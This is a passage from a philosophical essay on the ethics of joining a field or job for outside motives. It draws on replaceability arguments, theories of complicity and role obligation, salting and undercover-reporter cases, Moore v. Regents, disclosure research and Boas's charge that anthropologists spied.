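| George refuses and the keen chemist takes the post | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| George refuses and the post stays empty | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If $p$ is the chance that the keen chemist takes the post when George refuses, the expected harm from refusing is

$$10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p.$$

This is more than 9 only if $p$ is above 87.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show how confident George would have to be. His only evidence is the word of the older chemist, who wants him to accept.

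The career advisers at 80,000 Hours introduced many of their readers to the replaceability argument and later played it down. Their article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) says readers would need a much more detailed analysis to be confident that replaceability makes their impact low. It adds that people who are a good fit for a job are probably not especially replaceable. If George is good enough for the laboratory to want him, he may therefore speed up the research more than he expects.

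George would also have to stay in the job for years without losing his reluctance. MacAskill recognises that people can burn out or adopt their colleagues' values, and suggests that philanthropists announce their intentions publicly so that changing their minds would be embarrassing. George could hardly do the same, because he would be telling the weapons laboratory that he intends to work slowly.

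Even if George does the subtraction correctly, it may not settle what he is permitted to do. McMahan imagines a man whom an enemy is about to murder. A bystander could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of the bystander's bones, so the bystander may refuse. The bystander then realises that the man's organs could save several other people but that the murderer might damage them, and so shoots the man in the head. The man is no worse off than if the bystander had done nothing, yet killing him seems wrong. He still has a right not to be killed, even though someone else is about to violate it.

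McMahan accepts that Jim may shoot the villager, so he allows that what would have happened anyway can matter. But if George's weapon injures someone, "someone else would have made it" is a poor answer to that person. George has a better answer if he can truthfully add that the weapon came later and injured fewer people because of him.

MacAskill's defence of some other careers relies partly on double effect. A trader who speculates on wheat to fund charities may make life harder for the global poor, but she doesn't intend that harm. Neither does a trader who speculates to buy a yacht. The two differ morally in what they do with their money and how carefully they avoid the most damaging trades. So MacAskill's case for the philanthropist depends mostly on the effects of her work, as Thomson and Scanlon would expect.

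### Taking part in a wrong

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they do together even if none of them makes a difference individually. In one of his examples, the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, so many aircraft took part that each crew could say, more or less truthfully, that the city would have burned without them. Kutz thinks the airmen were still accountable for the firestorm because they intentionally did their part in the raid. They could do that without wanting the city to burn, just as a hired painter can paint a house without wanting it painted.

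On this view, George would share responsibility for the weapons if he did the research for his wages. It is less clear whether he would share it if he joined to slow the research down. He would have to do some useful work to keep the job, and he would do that work as a member of the team. The same problem arises for people who join an AI company because they fear AI.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). The degree depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly someone contributes to it, how important the contribution is, and how far the person shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Rejecting the purpose therefore reduces a person's blame without removing it.

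They also think complicity can be the right choice overall. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed and treated refugees in camps where many of the killers were in control, which also helped sustain the killers. Some aid workers left in protest and others stayed. Those who stayed could reasonably believe they had chosen the lesser evil and still think they had something to answer for.

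A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre makes a related complaint about MacAskill's philanthropists. Someone who earns money in finance to donate it can feel wholly responsible for the good she does, while she shares responsibility for the harm with everyone else in the industry. The post quotes a man who says he worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. He says everyone involved in turning mortgages into securities would have to give "more than they have ever made" to charity to undo the harm.

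His answer is about the industry as a whole. A single trader may add much less harm than her share of the total if someone else would have taken her job. But if every trader subtracts the harm a replacement would have done from her own share, nobody is responsible for the damage. Replaceability is a reasonable way to estimate what will change if one person joins, but a much less convincing way to decide who is to blame afterwards.

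### Whether a career is a special kind of choice

In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi thinks that people are entitled to choose a career largely for their own reasons, provided that it isn't wrong in itself, as killing for hire is. He argues that the *maximalist* view, which requires people to choose the career in which they can do the most good, asks too much. A career, like a marriage, shapes the person one becomes, and a man has no duty to marry a woman just because the wedding would make her, her family and all their friends happy.

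Cholbi is stricter about particular jobs within a career. A neuroscientist who understands addiction can study how to treat it or how to make cigarettes more addictive. People should avoid jobs that are wrong in themselves and also do their *fair share* to improve the world, meaning what they would have to do if everyone else did their part. The share is larger for people with more advantages. Anyone who can't find a suitable job can do their share by volunteering or giving to charity.

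In Cholbi's main example, Gina, a biochemist, has two job offers. She would enjoy doing immunology research at a university, where her work might eventually lead to treatments for unpleasant but not life-threatening diseases. A company wants her to lobby officials to approve a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. Cholbi thinks it is permissible for her to choose the university, because a duty to take the lobbying job would also require her to take every later job like it, and because the company can find other qualified lobbyists. MacAskill also appeals to replaceability, but he uses it to defend taking a job that does harm rather than to excuse someone from a job that would do more good. Cholbi concedes that if Gina were the only person who could get the drug approved, it might be reasonable to require her to do it.

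Cholbi's duties also apply outside work. Killing and swindling people are wrong there too, and people can do their fair share in their spare time. The permission to choose a career without maximising the good it does is special to careers. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figures for the value of reducing existential risk may feel obliged to enter whichever field would let them reduce it most. On Cholbi's view, entering that field would be admirable but not required.

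Neither of Cholbi's duties requires people to share their employer's purpose. The essay ends with an online post by a man who handles environmental compliance for an oil producer in Alberta. He likes his job but thinks society should use less oil, and he feels like a fraud. A colleague says she is changing the industry from the inside, but he doesn't think he can make that excuse because he is "just a minion". Cholbi leaves it to readers to advise him. By Cholbi's own standards, the man should ask whether the company does serious wrong and whether he is doing his fair share. His disagreement with the company is not by itself a reason to leave.

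The comparison with marriage also suggests a reason for caution, which is that a job may shape a person's character even if they took it for other reasons. Cholbi quotes the philosopher Norman Care, who wrote that "one may be, in important part, one's career". Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that people form their characters around what they choose, even if they choose it only as a means and with regret. This is a claim about choice rather than a psychological finding, but it is plausible for a job that takes up forty hours a week. George might join the laboratory to slow it down and, ten years later, want its weapons tests to succeed.

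## What joining a field commits a person to

When a nurse starts a night shift, she takes on duties such as answering patients' bells and staying until someone relieves her. She has these duties whether she became a nurse out of compassion or because the hospital was the only employer in town. A person who joins a field for outside reasons may still feel like a guest there and think its duties are for colleagues who care about its purpose.

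In *Role Obligations* (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon defined a *role obligation* as a moral requirement that "attaches to an institutional role". The role's function determines what the obligation requires, and the role itself gives the obligation its force. A. John Simmons, a critic who quotes this definition, lists citizen, sister and bus driver among the roles Hardimon had in mind. A bus driver has to stop for passengers because buses exist to carry them, even if she took the job to gather material for a novel.

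Philosophers disagree about why such obligations bind anyone. Hardimon described a standard view in which people acquire the duties of a job by agreeing to take it, while roles that nobody agrees to take, such as sister, create few duties or none. He thought that, even for jobs, this view left out the vital fact that people *identify* with their roles. A judge who identifies with her role treats "a judge should do this" as a reason to do it, without checking what she agreed to when she took office. Stefan Sciaraffa argues that such a person gains meaning and self-determination by carrying out her duties, so carrying them out is part of her own good. On Sciaraffa's account, identification creates a moral duty when combined with *fair play*, the principle that people who benefit from others' restraint should show the same restraint.

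If identification were the whole explanation, a vaccine researcher who never came to think of herself as one would have weaker duties than her colleagues. That seems wrong, since the volunteers in her trial take the same risks as the volunteers in theirs. Simmons's reply to Hardimon, *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), avoids this result by defending a version of the standard view, on which the researcher has these duties because she took on the role, whatever she hoped to get from it. Similarly, a man who borrows money to spite his brother is as obliged to repay the bank as any other borrower.

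Simmons seems to be right about the duty, though Hardimon and Sciaraffa better explain what it is like to have one. A researcher who doesn't identify with her role lacks one good reason to do what it requires, and this will probably matter most when the work is tedious and nobody is watching. But consent also limits what she owes. She agreed to run honest trials, and that doesn't require her to love vaccines. George, the chemist who might join a weapons laboratory to slow it down, would owe his employer much less, because a contract can't create a duty to be good at doing something seriously wrong.

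### Reasons for a rule and reasons for an act

Following a rule sometimes looks pointless, or even harmful, in a particular case. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), Rawls addressed this problem with the example of a boy who asks his father why a man is in jail. The father answers that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father gives a different kind of answer, about stopping people from doing things that would leave everyone else too uneasy to sleep. Rawls associated the first answer with a judge, who looks back at what the man did, and the second with a legislator, who looks ahead to what a system of punishment will achieve.

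Rawls defended utilitarianism against the charge that it would permit officials to frame an innocent man to stop a wave of crime. He asked readers to imagine an institution, which he called "telishment", that gave officials this power. It is hard to see who would check the officials, and citizens wouldn't know whether a convict was guilty or whether they would be next. Medical research would have the same problem if researchers could adjust their results whenever they thought the public would benefit. A doctor who read that a vaccine was 90% effective couldn't tell whether researchers had found this or made it up for the public's good.

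Promises work in a similar way. Rawls thought the point of promising was to give up the freedom to do whatever later seems best overall, so that people can plan ahead. Someone who says he broke his promise because breaking it was best overall hasn't understood what a promise is. Teaching notes on Rawls from MIT OpenCourseWare compare such a person to a baseball player who asks for a fourth strike, whose request is most kindly interpreted as a question about the rules.

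Suppose a trial plan requires the vaccine researcher to report everyone who dropped out, and leaving out six awkward cases would get the vaccine approved a month sooner. She can't justify the omission by appealing to national prestige, and a colleague who cares only about preventing disease can't justify it by appealing to the lives that earlier approval might save, even though trial plans exist to save lives. On Rawls's account, then, devotion to a field's purpose doesn't entitle someone to break its rules any more than an outside aim does.

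The argument applies to less of a field than of a game, because Rawls used "practice" for an activity that rules define, and no rule determines which virus a scientist studies next. Where the rules leave a choice open, people can decide on general grounds, including reasons from outside the field. A researcher who thinks a rule is bad can also argue for changing it, as a legislator would.

Rawls allowed that the practice of promising may include an excuse for breaking a promise when keeping it would have had *extremely severe* consequences. Someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on her work might overuse this excuse, because she could find such consequences in most weeks. But the excuse is part of the practice, so it has to be one that other participants would recognise. Researchers may stop a clinical trial early if the drug is killing people, and an independent committee often reviews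 the data to advise them. If a researcher alone decides when the stakes are high enough, she has the general discretion that Rawls thought participants in a practice must not have.

### Union organisers and undercover reporters

American law offers a practical test of what people owe when they take a job for someone else's purposes. Trade unions sometimes send members to take jobs at non-union companies and organise the workers there, a tactic both sides call *salting*. In the Supreme Court case *NLRB v. Town & Country Electric, Inc.* (1995), a non-union contractor advertised for licensed electricians in Minnesota and refused to interview ten of the eleven union members who applied. An employment agency hired the eleventh, who lost the job within days. The applicants intended to organise the company's workers, and the union would have paid them for that while the company paid them for electrical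 work.

The law protects "employees" from anti-union discrimination, and the company argued that people paid by a union weren't employees. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law, disagreed, and the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the agency. The Court noted that a person can serve two masters at once under the common law, and reasoned that a worker who is wiring sockets is under the company's control, whoever else is paying him. It borrowed the example of a city detective who takes a job as a waiter and searches customers' pockets while serving their meals. He serves the meals for the restaurant and does the searches for the city.

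The company also feared that organisers would quit at a bad moment or sabotage its work. The justices replied that a worker whose family wants to move may quit too, and that the company could offer fixed-term contracts or negotiate a notice period. It could dismiss anyone who broke the law.

The applicants in the NLRB's *Toering Electric Co* (2007) seem to have had much less interest in working. An electricians' union had made the company a target in 1994 and accused it of refusing to hire union members. To settle the charges, the company offered six members jobs in 1995, and none turned up. The union boasted in its newsletter that the campaign had "put a big hurt" on the business. In 1996 the union sent in the résumés of 18 people. Five had no dates for past work, five more were between one and six years out of date, and one belonged to a member who hadn't taken up the previous year's offer.

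The National Labor Relations Board decided by three votes to two that the law protects only applicants who are *genuinely interested* in working for the employer (NLRB press release, 2007). If the employer produces evidence that raises a reasonable doubt, such as insults on the application form, the government's lawyer must prove that the interest was real. The majority reasoned that "one cannot be denied what one does not genuinely seek". The dissenters thought that even applicants who didn't want the job could help expose unlawful discrimination, much as "testers" sent by civil rights groups do when they apply for housing. The majority answered that evidence of hostility towards such applicants could still help others who did want to be hired.

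The new test doesn't require a pure motive. An electrician who takes the job mainly to organise his colleagues passes if he would really turn up and do the wiring. The test still appears to be the law. William Cowen, then the agency's acting general counsel, told its regional offices in *Guidance for Investigating Salting Cases* (2025) that the test "governs all salting cases". The first precedent that the board's expanded Republican majority reversed concerned workers' outbursts, not salting, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

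Cowen's guidance also shows how easily a test of interest can become a test of outlook. It reasonably treats a list of skills that includes "filing charges" as a warning sign, though Cowen says that an honest record of union work is not disqualifying by itself. But it also treats gaps in employment, short jobs and vague descriptions of past duties as possible signs of insincerity, and plenty of people who badly need work have all of these on their résumés. An applicant's testimony that she would have accepted the job isn't enough. If the regional office concludes from her side's evidence that she wasn't genuinely interested, it should dismiss the complaint without asking the employer for evidence. If it can't decide, it must also hear from the employer.

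In 1992 two ABC television reporters, Lynne Dale and Susan Barnett, used false identities and references to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, after the network heard that the chain's stores were selling spoiled meat. Barnett worked at a deli counter for two weeks and Dale wrapped meat for one. Their hidden cameras recorded about 45 hours of film, some of which appeared to show staff grinding expired beef with fresh beef and putting new dates on old fish. Food Lion sued over the reporters' methods but did not contest the truth of the broadcast in the lawsuit.

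A jury awarded Food Lion $1,400 for fraud, $1 for disloyalty, $1 for trespass and more than $5.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $315,000. The Fourth Circuit's *Food Lion, Incorporated v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1999) upheld only the $2 for disloyalty and trespass. The court rejected the fraud claim because Food Lion had paid the reporters for work they actually did. One supervisor had said that Dale would "make a good meat wrapper", and another recommended rehiring Barnett. Neither reporter had promised to stay for any length of time. The punitive damages depended on the fraud claim, so the court reversed them too. The First Amendment prevented Food Lion from recovering the sales it lost because of the broadcast.

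The judges upheld the other two claims, disloyalty and trespass, because the reporters had deliberately worked against Food Lion, for ABC's benefit, while on Food Lion's payroll. The reporters trespassed by secretly filming in areas closed to the public, not by lying on their applications. The Fourth Circuit stressed that the ruling was narrow. Someone whose day job leaves her too tired to do her night job well is not disloyal in this sense, because she doesn't intend to harm her night employer. The judges were predicting how state courts would rule, and they were wrong about North Carolina, which does not recognise disloyalty as a separate ground for suing an employee.

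A non-union company might dislike an organiser as much as Food Lion disliked the reporters. The cases came out differently partly because federal law protects organising, so an employer has no right to forbid it. No such law protected secret filming for a rival employer. A worker's obligations therefore depend on what the employer is entitled to ask, however much it dislikes the worker's outside aim.

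People owe even less loyalty to a field than to a company, because a field's purpose may conflict with the interests of the organisations in it. Dale and Barnett worked against Food Lion, but if the film was accurate, they helped the public get food that was fit to eat. A scientist who reports that her laboratory invented its data may harm the laboratory, but she is doing what her field requires. Joining a field commits people to its standards and to everyone who relies on those standards. Anything they owe a particular employer comes from their contract, and that can't include helping to hide fraud.

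### Lawyers who serve a cause

A person can share a client's general goal and still fail the client. The civil rights lawyer Derrick Bell supervised many school desegregation cases for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund before he became a professor. In *Serving Two Masters* (1976), he argued that lawyers kept demanding racially balanced schools when many of the Black parents they represented cared more about how well their children were taught. In Boston, Black community groups wanted any desegregation plan to put the quality of education first. In Atlanta, the local branch of the NAACP accepted a settlement that limited busing and put Black administrators in charge of much of the school system, but the national organisation opposed it.

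The lawyers had serious reasons for persisting. They thought white officials would never fund Black children's schools fairly unless white children attended them too. They also thought every Black child had a right to a desegregated school, including those whose parents hadn't joined a local group, so no such group could bargain that right away. In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of thousands, and the lawyer can't ask all of them what they want. Bell worried that in practice this left the lawyers free to follow their own ideals and those of the donors who paid for the cases.

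Bell took his title from the biblical warning that nobody can serve two masters, but the Supreme Court later held that an electrician can serve both an employer and a union. The warning and the ruling can both be right, because the employer and the union want different tasks from the electrician. He can wire sockets in the morning and talk to colleagues about the union at lunch. A civil rights lawyer's cause and her clients' wishes, however, may call for different results from the same lawsuit. She then has to choose, and her role requires her to put her clients first, even if her cause is nobler than theirs. The remedy has to be some way for clients to find out that their lawyer wants something else, and to overrule her. Keeping idealists out of civil rights law can't be the remedy, since few other lawyers would have taken the cases.

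Lawyers who work on existential risk often have no client who could overrule them. John Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024), the first empirical study of this group, draws on 53 interviews and fieldwork at the Legal Priorities Project. The lawyers hope to represent future generations, who, as one of them put it, "don't get to chime in". They use what Bliss calls a "priorities methodology", meaning formal procedures for choosing the goals and strategies with the most impact while guarding against cognitive biases.

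Such procedures may well lead to better choices than a lawyer's hunches would. But they don't replace the check that mattered in Boston, where parents could say that their lawyers had misunderstood them. Nobody born in 2200 can tell a lawyer in 2026 that the lawyer misjudged their interests. Bliss treats accountability as a central problem for these lawyers, and notes that critics accuse the wider movement of drawing attention away from present injustices.

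Bell's problem fully applies again once such a lawyer takes a living client. Suppose an illustrator sues an AI company for copying her drawings, and her lawyer took the case hoping for a ruling that would slow the whole industry. The company offers a generous settlement, and the illustrator wants to accept it, which would end the case without a ruling. Under American rules of professional conduct, the decision to settle belongs to the client. Even if the lawyer is right that a ruling would do far more good than the money, she must tell the illustrator about the offer and accept it if the illustrator tells her to.

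### Whether a field may exclude people for their motives

If an outsider has the same duties as everyone else, the people who run a field may wonder whether they can refuse someone they expect to neglect those duties. The best-known disputes about this involve creationists. Marcus Ross, who believes the Earth is at most about 10,000 years old, earned a doctorate in geosciences from the University of Rhode Island in 2006. His dissertation was about mosasaurs, marine reptiles that died out about 66 million years ago, and it used the conventional dates. His supervisor, David Fastovsky, called the work impeccable when Cornelia Dean wrote about the case in The New York Times in 2007. Ross explained that he regarded palaeontology and scripture as separate frameworks for studying the past, and that he had worked within the first.

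Eugenie Scott, who then led an organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, told Dean that admissions committees could fairly consider an applicant's views when they were so far from standard science. She called this discrimination on the basis of science, not religion. A doctorate also gives its holder authority outside the university. While Ross was still a student, he appeared in a video promoting intelligent design, and its publicity mentioned his doctoral studies. Those who share Scott's view can also argue that places in doctoral programmes are scarce, and that a scientist should be willing to let evidence change his mind about the age of the Earth.

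On the other side, the examiners could check whether the dissertation's methods were sound. A reader could take all of its claims as conditional, describing what the fossils show if the standard dates are right. Scientists often work with models they don't believe, and an atheist can write an excellent thesis on the doctrine of the Trinity. To deny Ross the degree, the examiners would have had to say what was wrong with his dissertation.

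Ross's defenders have the better case about the degree, but Scott's concern is reasonable for some jobs. A degree mostly certifies work already done, while hiring someone to teach first-year geology means predicting what he will do in a classroom with no examiners present. A committee can ask every candidate whether they will teach the standard dates and the evidence for them, and it can turn down anyone who says no. If Ross said yes and his past teaching was consistent with that answer, his private beliefs would be a poor reason to refuse him.

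Jonathan Wells opposed his colleagues' beliefs more openly. He wrote that his studies, his prayers and the teachings of Sun Myung Moon, the founder of the Unification Church, had convinced him to devote his life to destroying Darwinism. He already had a doctorate in religious studies when he earned a second, in molecular and cell biology, from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994. He co-wrote conventional research papers on frog embryos. In *Icons of Evolution* (2000), he accused biology textbooks of misleading students about the evidence for evolution. The biologist Jerry Coyne and other reviewers said the book misrepresented the research.

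Wanting to overthrow Darwinism doesn't by itself conflict with the purpose of biology, which is to explain living things. If Darwin was badly wrong, biologists should want to know. Wells's aim was a problem because he had settled on the answer before he studied the subject. A motive like that is a good reason to check someone's work more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the work is correct. The papers on frog embryos should be judged on their evidence about frogs, and Coyne could show what was wrong with the book without mentioning Moon.

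Motives matter more when other people have to rely on a judgement they can't easily check, such as advice to a school board on textbooks. By 2000 a board would have had good grounds to turn Wells down as an adviser, because he had announced his aim and published a book that experts considered misleading. Without a record like that, the board would have to guess at a candidate's motives, and it would probably guess against anyone whose views were unusual. A field in which nearly everyone agrees needs some people who will question what the rest take for granted.

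Michael Dini, a biologist at Texas Tech University, refused to write recommendations for students unless they affirmed a scientific account of human origins. After a student complained, the US Justice Department opened an inquiry in 2003. Dini changed his policy so that students had to explain the scientific account but didn't have to say that they believed it, and the department closed the case. The new policy tested competence without asking about belief, so a creationist who had studied hard could answer honestly and completely, and a student who accepted evolution still had to know how it works.

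## What participants must disclose, and fields used as cover

Michael Dini's students could keep their beliefs about human origins private because readers of his recommendation letters only needed to know how well the students understood biology. Most people in a field also keep some aims private, and usually nobody is worse off. More is at stake when someone has to rely on a participant's judgement, as patients rely on doctors, or lets a stranger in because of the field she appears to work in.

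### From privacy to lying

Suppose the vaccine researcher who wants her country to be first is recruiting volunteers for a trial, and her government has promised her a new institute if the trial starts by June. She can avoid telling the volunteers about her aims in several ways, some much worse than others.

Some of what she leaves out is *private*. The volunteers don't need to know that she took up vaccines after a divorce, and they have no right to hear it. Leaving out the institute is *silence*, because a volunteer might well want to know that she has a reason to hurry. She says nothing in both cases, so we can only tell them apart by asking what the other person needs to know.

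She could instead use *selective emphasis*, mentioning the institute in one line on page nine of the consent form and spending the whole meeting on the children the vaccine may save. Everyone who argues for anything does some of this, and it is mostly harmless when listeners expect it and can hear from the other side, but volunteers don't expect it from a doctor.

To *mislead* people is to give them a false belief without saying anything false. Suppose a researcher stands to gain from a trial but owns no shares in the manufacturer. If a volunteer asks whether she stands to gain, she would mislead him by replying only that she owns no shares, whereas answering no would be a *lie*.

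American perjury law treats misleading and lying very differently. In Bronston v. United States (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had once had one. He had also had a personal account. The US Supreme Court threw out his conviction because his answer was true and the lawyer should have noticed that it didn't answer the question. That makes sense in a courtroom because a lawyer's job is to be suspicious. A volunteer has no such job, so misleading her harms her about as much as lying to her would.

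### What a doctor had to tell John Moore

In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a Supreme Court of California case, the leukaemia patient John Moore accused his doctor, David Golde, of withholding information and lying to him. In October 1976 Golde, who worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, advised Moore to have his spleen removed. Before the operation, Golde arranged to take parts of the spleen for research without telling him. Over the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle several times to give samples of blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, because he had been told that his health required it and that only Golde's team could take them.

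Golde used Moore's white blood cells to develop a cell line, a culture that can reproduce indefinitely, and the university applied for a patent on it in 1981. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, Golde and the others repeatedly told him they had none. They had said their research was purely academic. Even if that was true at first, it was no longer true by May 1979, when Golde began working towards a patent.

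The lower court had rejected Moore's complaint without hearing evidence, so the justices assumed its allegations were true and asked whether he could sue. They decided that he didn't own the cells after they left his body, but that he could sue Golde for hiding his interests. Under their ruling, a doctor seeking a patient's consent to a procedure must disclose any personal interest, "whether research or economic", that is unrelated to the patient's health but could sway the doctor's advice.

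The Supreme Court of California based this duty on the risk that Golde's interests would influence his advice, not on a need to protect Moore's finances. A doctor may therefore not need to mention an interest that plays an insignificant part in the recommendation. Moore had no claim over the first blood tests, because he didn't allege that Golde had any plans for his cells at that point. The university, the companies and a researcher who worked with Golde had no such duty of their own, since none of them was Moore's doctor.

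The duty to disclose an aim therefore seems to depend on whether another person relies on the participant's judgement and whether the aim could change what the participant does. The aim needn't be selfish. Golde would have had to tell Moore about his research even if he had wanted only to cure leukaemia and had given every dollar away. Good advice doesn't remove the duty either. Removing Moore's grossly enlarged spleen improved his condition, but Moore was still entitled to know what else Golde wanted from the operation.

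By this standard, the vaccine researcher must tell her volunteers about the institute, because the deadline might tempt her to skip a safety check. She needn't tell them that she loves her country if this doesn't affect the trial, but she isn't a good judge of whether it does. The justices pointed out that a doctor might take his research into account "consciously or unconsciously", so she should consider what a sensible volunteer would worry about as well as what she notices in herself.

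The justices saw that disclosure might distract patients from their own health, but said patients are entitled to decide for themselves where their interests lie. Stanley Mosk, one of the dissenters, thought this right would do patients little good in court. To win damages for a failure to disclose, a patient must show that a reasonable person would have refused the procedure if properly informed, and few people would refuse an operation they badly needed. Mosk had a point about damages, but patients can do more with the information than refuse a procedure. Moore, for example, could have asked another doctor whether he needed to keep flying to Los Angeles.

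Outside medicine, people rely on one another's judgement to very different degrees. Someone who reads a mathematician's proof can check every line, so the mathematician doesn't owe the reader an account of her aims. Students who let a teacher change how they think rely more on her judgement, so her position is closer to Golde's. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, had to decide how much to tell its students about its concern with AI.

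### Whether people must be moved by the reasons they give

A participant also has to give reasons to people she will never meet, such as taxpayers. Political philosophers have debated whether it is honest to give reasons that are not one's own, mostly in discussing religious citizens. Robert Audi holds that citizens who support a law restricting other people's freedom should have an adequate secular reason for it, and that this reason should *sufficiently motivate* them. It need not be their only motive, but it must be strong enough that they would still support the law without the others.

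For example, suppose a man wants shops to close on Sundays because God commanded a day of rest, but he tells his neighbours that shop workers need a day off with their families. Audi would accept this if the workers' needs alone would have been enough for the man to support the law. If the man would stop supporting it if he lost his faith, Audi would say he shouldn't campaign for it, even if everything he says about shop workers is true.

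A harder case shows why someone might agree with Audi. In *Motive Matters*, the political scientist Michael Neblo imagines someone who opposes affirmative action only because he dislikes Black people. Reasonable people disagree about the policy, so he can borrow respectable arguments against it. Neblo thinks we would still agree that he isn't reasoning with his fellow citizens in good faith.

Audi's critics object that people often don't know which of their reasons move them, and that their neighbours know even less. It also seems odd that two citizens could make the same sound argument for a law when only one of them is entitled to make it. The people who must live under the law can examine the argument, and if it is good, they have a good reason to accept the law.

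The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman requires less. His *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) separates *sincerity*, which means believing what one says, from *candour*, which means disclosing what one knows. A sincere judge believes that the reasons in her written opinion are enough to justify her decision, but she needn't have been moved by them or list her other reasons. Schwartzman later extended the sincerity requirement to citizens and other officials. Rawls similarly thought people should sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer are sufficient.

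Suppose the vaccine researcher tells a parliamentary committee that the vaccine deserves public money because it will save lives. She believes this, but she works on the vaccine for national prestige. On Schwartzman's view she has done nothing wrong. Audi's view covers her only if we extend it, because the only way she proposes to restrict anyone's freedom is by spending their taxes. The test would then apply to her motive for supporting the grant, since the grant is all she is asking the committee for. Saving lives might easily be enough to make her support the grant, even if it wouldn't be enough to make her spend twenty years in a laboratory. But if she would oppose the grant whenever a foreign laboratory was going to receive it, she fails Audi's test, though she still passes Schwartzman's.

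She fails both tests if she privately thinks the disease is too rare to justify the cost and says the opposite. She could avoid this by telling the committee that she wouldn't fund the vaccine herself, but that it should, given its announced priorities. As the title *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity* indicates, the political theorist Brian Carey would require honesty instead of sincerity, and such a statement seems honest.

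Schwartzman's rule is better for a field's public case, because the committee can hire its own experts to check whether the vaccine will save lives. But sincerity isn't enough when people rely on the speaker's judgement. Golde, for example, may have sincerely believed that every visit was good for Moore. Audi's test is also useful to the researcher in private. If she finds that saving lives wouldn't motivate her at all, she should suspect that she has examined the evidence that the vaccine will save lives less carefully than she thinks.

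### When disclosure makes advice worse

When people have to rely on the judgement of someone with a conflict of interest, the usual remedy is disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. Disclosure takes little effort and seems to let people protect themselves.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurately guessing how much money it held. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely before sending the estimators a suggestion. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate. In two other groups, they earned more when the estimators guessed high, and in one of these the researchers told the estimators how their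 adviser was paid.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict of interest about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators' average guesses were about $14, $17 and $18 respectively. Disclosure made estimators more sceptical, so they guessed about $6 below the advice when they knew of the conflict and only about $3 below it when they didn't. But the advice was about $4 higher after disclosure, so their guesses ended up slightly higher than those of estimators who hadn't been told. They also earned less than those estimators, while their advisers earned more.

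Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. An adviser who expects people to discount her advice can inflate it to compensate. She may also feel that she no longer owes people balanced advice once they have been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, found evidence for both reasons and a partial remedy, which was to show people unbiased advice next to the biased advice.

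Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people feel more uncomfortable turning down advice after an adviser has admitted to a conflict of interest, because refusing would suggest they think the adviser is corrupt. A patient whose doctor says "I should mention that I get paid for each person I enrol" may trust the advice less but find it harder to say no.

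Disclosure does not always backfire. The students were strangers giving advice about coins, and they had no reputation to lose. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that other experiments had better results, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. But they think disclosure works best in experiments that make an adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Doctors with a conflict of interest are often biased without knowing it, and patients rarely imagine that a doctor they like is misleading them. Doctors also tend to rate the influence of drug company gifts lower than patients do, according to research cited in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*.

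The estimators struggled mainly because they couldn't look at the jar themselves, so they knew the advice was too high but not by how much. The vaccine researcher's volunteers would be in the same position if she told them about the institute and did nothing else. She should tell both them and the ethics committee, which could have someone else decide when the trial is ready to start. Disclosure helps most when it reaches people who can change something. Disclosing her aim also doesn't excuse her from running the trial carefully. Someone who announces an altruistic outside aim may need this reminder more than most, since being open about it already feels like good behaviour.

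### Anthropologists who spied

People who use a field as *cover* can't disclose their real aims, because they rely on its reputation to gain access or information, and this works only while others believe they are there for the field's own purpose. The undercover reporters at Food Lion used supermarket jobs this way for a few weeks. Several American anthropologists used their research as cover in Central America during the First World War, which led to one of the best-known disputes in the history of their field.

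In December 1919, The Nation published a letter from Franz Boas, a founder of academic anthropology in the United States, under the heading "Scientists as Spies". Boas wrote that four anthropologists, whom he didn't name, had "prostituted science by using it as a cover for their activities as spies." According to the anthropologist David Price's article "Anthropologists as Spies", also published in The Nation, they were Samuel Lothrop, Sylvanus Morley, Herbert Spinden and John Mason.

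In a passage quoted in the Times of San Diego's *Franz Boas* (2018), Boas was willing to excuse a businessman who spied for his country, but he held scientists to a stricter standard because they devote their lives to the service of truth. He also had a more practical argument that doesn't depend on this high view of scientists. Because of the spies, he wrote, every nation would now distrust "the visiting foreign investigator who wants to do honest work".

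Ten days later the American Anthropological Association censured Boas. Its council called his claim unjustified and said it didn't represent the association's opinion. Three of the four accused men voted for the motion. Mason didn't, and later wrote Boas an apologetic letter saying he had spied out of patriotic duty. Price thinks rivalries between institutions, personal dislikes and possibly anti-Semitism played a part. The council seems to have worried less about whether the accusation was true than about whether publishing it would make fieldwork harder for everyone else.

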